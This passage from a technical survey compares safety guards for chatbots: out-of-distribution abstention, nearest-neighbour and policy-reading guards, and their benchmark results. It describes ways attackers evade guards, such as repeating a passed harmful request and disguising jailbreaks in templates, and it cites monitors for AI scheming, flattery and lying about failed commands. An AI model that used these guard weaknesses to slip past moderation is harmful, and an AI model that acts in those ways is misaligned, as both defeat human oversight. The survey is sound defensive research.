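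Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a learner can acquire such a detector from familiar data alone. They find a condition that any learnable problem must meet and use it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings, though they note that some of those settings may not occur in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, no longer require one sample size to be enough for every case, and several of the negative results then become positive. But an operator who doesn't know which case applies doesn't know in advance how many safe texts are enough.

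### Abstaining with a guarantee

A stronger guarantee is possible if the guard can look at a whole batch of unlabeled queries before it decides where to abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved one that holds even if an attacker chooses the queries. Their method assumes that the correct labels follow some rule in a known class of limited complexity, such as all flat boundaries. It works like this:

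1. Train a classifier h from the class on the labeled library.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the library but disagrees with it on many of the queries.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such classifier.

The true rule also agrees with h on the library. If h were wrong about many of the remaining queries, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind step 2 looks for, so the search would not have stopped. The method therefore makes few errors on the queries it answers. It also abstains on few texts from the library distribution P, because the classifiers it compares agree there.

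The sum of these two rates is at most about √(V/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in 384 dimensions, V is 385, so with n = 7,050 exemplars √(V/n) is 0.23. Goldwasser and colleagues can't guarantee a low abstention rate on live traffic, since all of it might be new, but they show that this rate exceeds the rate on P by at most TV(P, Q).

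The unlabeled queries are essential. If an attacker finds one harmful request that the guard passes and sends it a thousand times, a test that looks at each query alone will pass every copy. In a batch of unlabeled queries, the copies form a dense cluster with no counterpart in the library.

This guarantee doesn't transfer to a nearest-neighbor guard, because the class of nearest-neighbor rules is too flexible. For any query outside the library, adding one exemplar at that point with the opposite label gives a rule that still agrees with the whole library. Step 2 would therefore always find a rival, and the guard would abstain on everything except exact copies of its exemplars. Even rules limited to n exemplars can label any n points in every possible way, so V is at least n and the bound is at least 1.

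A gap between safe and unsafe texts can replace the limit on complexity. Suppose every safe text is at least γ from every unsafe one, including texts in categories nobody has seen yet. If a guard copies its nearest exemplar's label and abstains when that exemplar is γ or more away, it never mislabels a text. By the earlier cell argument, it abstains on at most r/(en) of library-like traffic on average.

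The weakness is that we can't use the library to confirm the gap for unseen harms. In the office library, where γ is at most 0.28, such a guard would abstain on the gambling request, but also on the password request.

Operators may care more about the total cost of errors and reviews than about two separate rates. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each abstention a fixed cost c, with an error costing 1. Their method chooses abstentions to minimize the worst loss that any rule consistent with the library could cause, and it achieves

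expected loss ≤ c · TV(P, Q) + 2V · log₂(3n) / n

If an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error and TV(P, Q) is 0.1, new traffic adds at most 0.01 to the loss. With 7,050 exemplars, the second term adds 0.04 when V = 10, but 1.57 when V = 385, which makes the bound useless. Like the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, this one assumes that the correct labels stay fixed, so neither covers a change of policy.

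### Abstaining when queries arrive one at a time

A chatbot's guard usually has to judge each query as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which each query is either an ordinary one, drawn from a fixed distribution, or anything an attacker chooses. The guard is never told which kind it received. Every wrong label counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an ordinary query, but abstaining on an attacker's query does not.

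If the guard can abstain and knows the distribution of ordinary queries, its total penalty over T queries grows only like V² log T, however many queries the attacker inserts. If it can't abstain, an attacker can force endless mistakes even when the correct rule is a single cutoff on a line, as in the earlier sequence of queries that alternate around the boundary.

It matters a lot whether the method knows that distribution. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) describes recent proofs that, without this knowledge, any method must make either about √T mistakes or about √T abstentions on ordinary queries for some classes with V = 1. For a million queries, √T is 1,000. An operator with a large log of ordinary traffic has partial knowledge of the distribution, since a log gives a good estimate of common queries but a poor one of rare ones.

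Montasser also drops the assumption that some rule in the class fits every label, which suits moderation because reviewers make mistakes and disagree. The method uses pairs of classifiers called brackets. It gives a label where both members of a pair agree, abstains where they differ, and gradually reduces the weight of pairs that give wrong labels. With one setting, over T queries, it abstains on at most about T^(2/3) ordinary queries and makes at most about T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best fixed rule. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each limit is 10,000 for a million queries.

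These results cover flat boundaries and some neural networks, but not a nearest-neighbor rule with an unlimited library. They also assume different feedback from what a real guard gets. In the main version, the learner sees the correct label after every query, while in Montasser's restricted version it sees the label only after queries it answered. An operator who reviews abstentions learns the labels of queries the guard did not answer, and rarely hears about a harmful request the guard let through.

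### Storing only safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a guard, T3, entirely around unfamiliarity. Its library holds about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions to chatbots, and it has no unsafe exemplars. T3 draws a ball around each stored text, reaching to that text's k-th nearest stored neighbor. It also draws a ball around each query, reaching to the k-th nearest other query in the same batch. It then computes four features, whose names have little to do with the usual precision and recall of a guard:

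- Precision is 1 if the query lies inside any stored text's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of stored texts' balls that contain the query, divided by k times the size of the library.
- Recall is the share of stored texts inside the query's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the query's ball contains any stored text, and 0 otherwise.

T3 uses three embedding models to compute 12 numbers for each query. It learns how these numbers vary among safe texts, using either a mixture of Gaussian distributions or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe examples. It then flags queries with unusual numbers as possible threats.

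The paper's theorem gives the expected value of each feature when queries and stored texts come from the same distribution. For a library of n texts and a batch of b queries, the expected recall is k/b, because a stored text is as likely as any other query to be among the k closest. The expected density is 1/n, and precision approaches 1 as the library grows. If 30% of harmful texts fall outside the region where safe texts occur, the average precision for harmful texts approaches 0.7. Coverage also falls when harmful and safe texts share a region but concentrate in different parts of it.

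These are averages over many queries, so the theorem doesn't provide a threshold for a single query or a limit on missed harms. An invoice scam that reads like a business email can have the same precision as a genuine one.

Recall and coverage also depend on what else is in the batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed both features, T3's FPR@95 on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Live batches may weaken both features because harm is rare there. Coverage is 0 only if the k texts nearest to the query, counting library and batch together, all come from the batch. If k is 5, the batch is as large as the library, and a harmful text is ten times as likely as a safe one to fall near the query, a batch of only harmful texts gives coverage of 0 for 62% of such queries. In a batch with 2.7% harmful texts, like the Bluesky sample, coverage is 0 for only 5% of them, compared with 3% of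 typical safe queries.

### How well T3 performed

Ganguly and colleagues report that their method, T3, has an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset, two collections of offensive posts. They compare these rates with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline", a guard called DuoGuard, but their own results include stronger rivals. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, scored 51.7% and 10.7%, which reduces T3's lead on the Davidson dataset from about eighteenfold to about threefold.

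The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way, but its figures fit the reverse, the share of harmful texts that pass when the guard accepts 95% of safe ones. One test with 250 safe and 46 harmful texts gave 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the results also correspond to whole numbers of prompts only as shares of the 600. On this reading, T3 missed 2.0% of the harmful texts in OffensEval while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones.

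The next table uses that reading to compare the SVM version of T3 with Ganguly and colleagues' baseline, a plain test of distance to the nearest stored texts.

| Test set | T3, harms missed | Plain distance, harms missed | T3, AUROC | Plain distance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 90.0% | 0.994 | 0.803 |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 94.3% | 0.991 | 0.772 |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 100.0% | 0.958 | 0.425 |
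| HarmBench | 58.5% | 95.5% | 0.810 | 0.560 |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 100.0% | 0.580 | 0.450 |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 99.7% | 0.608 | 0.221 |

The plain distance test did badly throughout. Its AUROC on BeaverTails was 0.221, which means that 78% of the time, a random harmful prompt was closer to the safe library than a random safe prompt was. A distance threshold would flag mostly harmless queries there. One likely reason is that many harmful prompts are short, ordinary questions or instructions, while safe prompts include long and unusual ones.

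T3 does much better, but mainly on offensive posts, which look least like instructions to a chatbot. On BeaverTails and XSTest, it ranks texts only slightly better than guessing. The OffensEval result also depends on the embedding model. With a model of 8 billion parameters, T3's figure was 39.8% instead of 2.0%.

### Unfamiliar or just from another dataset?

In most of these tests, the safe texts come from the same collections as T3's library and the harmful texts come from somewhere else. T3 can therefore succeed by recognizing that a social media post is not an instruction to a chatbot. Fomin found that a classifier could usually identify a text's dataset from hidden states, which makes this shortcut plausible. A live guard also receives harmless posts, for example when a user asks for a translation of one, and these tests don't measure how many T3 would flag.

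The same doubt applies to T3's results in specialized fields and other languages. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on harmful texts about programming and human resources, and about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues see this as evidence that harm leaves a similar geometric signature everywhere. But T3 could equally be flagging unfamiliar subjects and sources. Testing it on harmless questions from the same fields and languages would separate the two explanations. In a test on WildGuardMix, the team counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those with harmless content, so a guard could score better by flagging unusual style.

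Two tests took both kinds of text from one source, and they had opposite results. The first used pairs of chatbot responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators had preferred one response to the other. No method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many of the preferred responses contain profanity and the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical.

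The second was OR-Bench, a benchmark that combines safe prompts guards often refuse by mistake with toxic ones. T3's AUROC was 0.911 or 0.934, depending on the version, so it can separate safe from harmful text within one benchmark. But the team had replaced its general library with 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. The result shows what T3 can do once an operator has collected thousands of difficult safe examples. The competing guards had no such help. The paper gives T3's best FPR@95 here as 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 43.5% for DuoGuard. If FPR@95 again counts missed harms, these figures don't directly measure over-refusal.

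Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether measuring a conversation's unfamiliarity helps an ordinary trained guard. They trained the guard on a restricted dataset and tested it on seven kinds of chatbot failure excluded from that dataset, such as scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a detector that measures Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations raised this to 44.8%.

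For three of the seven kinds, the prompts came from the same source as the training data and only the chatbot's response was new, so a detector couldn't rely on spotting an unusual prompt. The gains for these three kinds were 4 to 11 percentage points. For insecure code, the share caught rose only from 0% to 1.8%. These failures differ from harmful requests, but the modest gains suggest that checking for unfamiliarity helps much less when the source of a text doesn't reveal the problem.

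### The review load from harmless new topics

A test for unfamiliar text also flags harmless text that is new. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the detector's training data. The guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's data, that share fell to 7.6%, and the detector still caught 44.8% of the failures.

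Suppose a guard screens 100,000 queries a day. Of these, 2,700 are harmful, including 108 from a category with no exemplars, and another 2,000 are harmless questions about a new topic. The unfamiliarity test is calibrated to flag 1% of familiar harmless queries. Suppose it also flags half of those 108 harmful queries.

| Flagged queries per day | Before storing safe examples | After |
|---|---|---|
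| Familiar and harmless | 953 | 953 |
| New topic, harmless | 1,968 | 152 |
| Absent harm | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 2,975 | 1,159 |

At two minutes per query, reviewers would need about 99 hours a day before the update and 39 hours after it. The share of flagged queries that are new harms rises from one in 55 to one in 21. If the 2,000 harmless questions covered 100 topics instead of one, and each topic needed 20 stored examples, the operator would have to label all 2,000 questions.

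Reviewing clusters instead of single queries would save much of this time, because one decision could cover 50 similar gambling requests. Bates and colleagues also analyze a standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, that limits the expected share of familiar queries among those flagged in a batch. It can flag queries only if their p-values are very small or many queries look unusual at once. With 999 held-out texts, no p-value can be below 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 queries with a 10% limit, the procedure then flags either nothing or at least 100 queries, so it would miss a new harm that appears five times a day unless many other queries looked unusual too. It also counts a harmless question on a new topic as a correct detection, so it doesn't reduce the time spent reviewing those questions.

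Storing safe exemplars also has a drawback. If reviewers add many harmless questions about gambling, later requests for help with illegal betting will have close neighbors and may no longer look unfamiliar. The Swahili experiment couldn't show this problem because it included no harmful Swahili conversations. When an operator adds safe exemplars on a new topic, the library also needs unsafe ones, because the guard will now vote on queries about that topic instead of abstaining.

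## Do trained or policy-reading guards handle new harms better?

When a guard abstains, a language model often checks the query instead. Developers may have fine-tuned this model on labeled harms, or they may give it a written policy along with each query. Either kind of model can label a gambling request without having an example of one.

### How these guards reach beyond their examples

A fine-tuned guard learns features that separate harmful from harmless texts in its training data, and applies the same features to every new text. The simplest version is a linear classifier, which flags a text if a weighted sum of its coordinates is positive. For the office library, we can base the weights on the difference between the unsafe and safe means and put the cutoff halfway between them:

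score = 0.747x₁ − 1.093x₂ + 0.05

The gambling request at (−0.8, 0.6) scores −1.20, and exemplar D, the harmless question about password policies, scores −1.21. The classifier therefore passes the gambling request about as confidently as it passes a training example labeled safe.

A language model has much richer features, such as whether the writer wants to deceive someone. That feature would help a guard catch invoice fraud if its training data covered other scams, but it wouldn't help with gambling, because a request to organize a card game needn't involve deception. Fine-tuned guards therefore depend on new harms sharing features with the harms in their training data.

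A policy-reading guard can instead apply a sentence such as "Do not help anyone gamble" to a request it has never seen. The two-world argument relied on a guard having the same information at a bank that forbids gambling and at a casino that allows it, so it doesn't apply when the two companies supply different policies. But if neither policy covers gambling, the guard again has the same input in both places, and the fraction of gambling requests it wrongly allows at the bank and the fraction it wrongly blocks at the casino add up to 1. The approach depends on someone having written a rule that covers the harm and on the model interpreting that rule as its author intended. A broader rule, such as a ban on anything that could cost customers money, would cover more unforeseen harms but could also block ordinary questions about shares.

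### Trained guards outside their categories

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group, tests content-safety guards on attacks against AI agents, which run code and use other software. Its main benchmark has 63,431 queries, and 46% of them are risky, including attempts to steal confidential data or keep an agent running endlessly. Content-safety guards mostly target subjects such as violence and hate, although some of their categories overlap with these attacks.

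WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard caught between 48% and 53% of the risky queries. Their precision and recall imply that they flagged only 0.5% to 2.3% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught 79% of the risky queries but flagged about 17% of the harmless ones. Some of the misses may be due to language rather than unfamiliar categories, because the benchmark covers 133 languages and several of these guards support only English or a handful of languages.

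Performance can also vary widely between categories within one field. On social media content in *Poly-Guard* (2025), guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. The paper suggests developers have paid too little attention to some risks.

Trained classifiers can also miss harmful requests in new disguises. The best classifier in *Reflex-Guard* missed all 60 prompts in a style that hides requests inside harmless-looking templates. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 let it catch all 60. The paper reports no false alarms at the lower threshold, but this is hard to reconcile with its precision figure, which implies about 124 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts at the higher threshold. Lowering a threshold can't remove false alarms.

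### Adding a category to a trained guard

Retraining a whole guard for each new harm is slow and can make it worse at detecting older harms. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) divides the work among specialist models and finds that updating one specialist preserves performance better than repeatedly fine-tuning a single guard.

*SingGuard-NSFA* makes the replaceable part much smaller. Its language model stays fixed, and each category gets a "head", a small neural network that turns the last token's hidden state into a risk score. Adding a head leaves the others unchanged. The guard takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per query when it uses these heads, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when it writes out its reasoning. Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added about 9 milliseconds.

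The Ant Group team also trained heads for agent attacks on top of Llama Guard 3. The guard's recall on the main benchmark rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, but the reported scores imply that the share of harmless queries it flagged also rose, from about 2% to 23%. Many of those queries were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic could be lower. The test also favors the new heads because the team generated the training data and the benchmark in similar ways. On queries adapted from five outside benchmarks, the heads raised F1 only from 82.3% to 85.3%.

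These heads also needed far more data than a few exemplars. The training sets for the five query categories each contained about 13,000 to 175,000 risky examples. The team generated these examples rather than collecting them from users. It gave 74 language models a written definition of each risk and asked for pairs of texts, one risky and one similar but harmless. An operator could fill a nearest-neighbor library the same way as soon as someone defines a new harm, although the paper doesn't test this.

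### What one observed attack can teach a guard

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to use the same few examples of a new attack. It tested six jailbreak strategies on three chatbots, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2. A language model turned the observed examples of each strategy into 1,000 variants that used the same strategy for different harmful requests.

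Fine-tuning the guard on these variants, with one observed example per strategy, cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% on average. The reduction was 93.6% for unseen modified versions of the strategies. Both figures are relative to the success rate before fine-tuning, so a 50% success rate would fall to about 0.2% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

Two of the alternatives resemble the guards in earlier sections. One showed Llama Guard 2 the five stored attacks most similar to the query, and the other trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. Both used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model in kNNGuard. Peng and colleagues present these results in charts without exact rates, but the ranking is clear:

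| Defense | Known strategies | Modified strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | 99.6% reduction, the largest | 93.6% reduction, the largest |
| Guard with five nearest attacks | Smaller reduction | Smaller reduction, but holds up better than the linear classifier |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | Smaller reduction | Loses much more of its effect |

Much of the fine-tuned guard's performance comes from the generated variants. Across the two test sets combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% of the time with all 1,000 variants per strategy. Adding the same variants only roughly halved the attack success rate against the linear classifier. Fine-tuning can change which features the guard uses, while the linear classifier uses fixed embeddings.

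The experiment didn't include a kNN vote, and it tested a weak version of retrieve-then-judge. Unlike Class-RAG, its retrieval method returned only attacks, so even a harmless query was judged alongside five harmful examples and no safe ones for contrast.

Every defense refused more ordinary chatbot queries than before, and the fine-tuned guard's refusals rose the least. But the researchers used queries already filtered to remove inappropriate content, which probably also removed many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms.

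These attacks disguised familiar harms in new ways. The underlying harmful requests came from a standard collection, and Llama Guard 2's original training probably covered many of them.

### Following a rule for the first time

Tests of policy-reading guards are closer to the gambling case, because the operator can supply a rule the guard has never seen. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gave several models new e-commerce rules at test time, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 64% of the violations, and 99% of its flags were correct. Its F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B and 0.91 for the paper's own YuFeng-XGuard model. When the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 was 0.67.

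YuFeng-XGuard's developers had trained it for this task. A language model wrote rules that either kept or reversed a text's original label, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorizing which texts were harmful. The developers also built the e-commerce test, which may have favored their guard.

Guards do worse when a rule bans something they normally allow, as when a bank forbids investment advice. *SingGuard* (2026) tests this case separately.

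| Usual label → label under the supplied policy | Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy | SingGuard-slow, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |

Even SingGuard-slow, which had the best average accuracy in the comparison, missed 43% of the newly forbidden content. Class-RAG had the opposite weakness in the test with reversed labels, where it applied new bans far more readily than new permissions. That test changed every exemplar at once, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that examples may enforce a new ban more reliably than a written rule alone.

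Longer policies are harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models policies with about 20 rules each and asked which rules a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts, which prevent a model from relying on what it already believes about harm.

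Exact matching is a strict standard. If errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. A model could also fail exact matching by missing one broken rule, but still correctly flag the conversation because it noticed another.

Training on policies helps most with similar policies. Adding policies to the training data of *UniGuard* raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark from the same domain, with only minor gains on two others. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, one specialized image guard scored 62.5 on familiar policy families and 39.5 on held-out policy definitions.

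General comparisons of guards rarely measure how well they follow a policy supplied at runtime. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gave gpt-oss-safeguard one broad policy for all three datasets, and recommends that future benchmarks test this ability.

### Learning rules from reported mistakes

An operator may not know which rule is missing until users report mistakes. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such reports into written rules without retraining the guard. At the end of each day, a language model reads the new reports and writes at most three general rules. The system merges similar rules and finds the ones relevant to each later query.

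General rules can be too broad, so LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different correct labels and writes narrower rules for them. For example, colleagues may share routine scheduling details but not a client's insurance records.

A general rule also needs enough evidence before the guard can use it. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, LiSA computes a cautious estimate of its reliability:

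confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The rule becomes active when this value reaches 0.55. If no reports contradict the rule, the value after s supporting reports is 0.05^(1/(s+1)). This is 0.549 after four reports and 0.607 after five, so the rule needs five. However, LiSA initially counts all of that day's reports with the same correct label as support, whatever their subject. One gambling report and four unrelated reports of missed harms could therefore activate a gambling rule immediately.

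Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent tasks. The guard received 50 or 60 queries a day and learned only from reports of its own mistakes. The table shows its final F1 when some of those reports had the wrong label.

| What the guard could look up | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
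| Similar past mistakes | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Looking up past mistakes works much like a retrieve-then-judge guard. With correct reports, general rules did better than lookup because one rule can cover many situations. With 20% wrong labels, they did slightly worse because a mistaken rule affects many later decisions, while a mistaken example affects only similar queries. LiSA needed its evidence requirement to avoid falling below simple case lookup at this noise level, since its F1 without the requirement was only 0.854.

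The test cases came from different scenarios than the reports but from the same benchmarks, so these results measure how well rules transfer within familiar kinds of harm. Reports may also be scarcer in practice. Users have a reason to report an agent that leaks their data, but little reason to report one that gives them forbidden help with gambling.

### Comparing the approaches

The figures below come from different tests and hardware, so they show only rough differences.

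| | Nearest-neighbor vote | Fine-tuned guard | Policy-reading guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent categories | Not measured directly | 48–79% of agent attacks caught, some in familiar categories | 64% of violations caught under new e-commerce rules |
| Updating | Seconds to minutes, once examples have labels | About 7 hours of fine-tuning in one test | As long as it takes to write the rule |
| Time per query | About 47 ms | 45–57 ms with heads, seconds with written reasoning | 258 ms for one 4-billion-parameter guard |
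| Tracing a verdict | The neighbors that voted | Usually a score for each category | The rule that the guard names |
| False alarms | Depend on nearby safe exemplars | 0.5–17% of harmless queries in the agent test | 1% of flags wrong under the e-commerce rules |

DynaGuard-4B, which had an F1 of 69.9% in *LPG* (2026), took 258 milliseconds. This speed suggests that a policy-reading guard can check live traffic, although DynaGuard-4B was several times slower than kNNGuard or a guard with heads.

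A guard that names the broken rule makes its verdict easier to check, but it may name the wrong rule. On one benchmark in *AdaGuard* (2026), the guard identified the exact set of broken rules 70.7% of the time. Written explanations can also mislead. YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict in the first token and explains it afterward, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict.

Some combinations have good experimental support. Class-RAG did much better on a new dataset when its fine-tuned judge received relevant examples. Rapid Response provides evidence for generating many variants of a new attack before fine-tuning, and LiSA provides evidence for adding narrower rules to general ones. When reports are unreliable, the general rules also need an evidence requirement.

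The evidence is weaker for running a fast guard first and a slower one second. *SingGuard-NSFA* recommends screening all traffic with its heads and using its written reasoning to examine flagged queries, but it tests the two modes separately. A second check on flagged queries can remove false alarms but can't catch harms the first guard passed.

To catch a category of harm missing from its examples, a nearest-neighbor guard would also have to send unfamiliar queries to a second guard. If it sends 3% of its traffic to a policy-reading guard that takes 258 milliseconds, the average time per query rises only from 47 to about 55 milliseconds. If half of all gambling requests are unfamiliar enough to be sent on, and the second guard catches 64% of those, this route stops 32% of all gambling requests. The second guard's policy would also need a rule against gambling.
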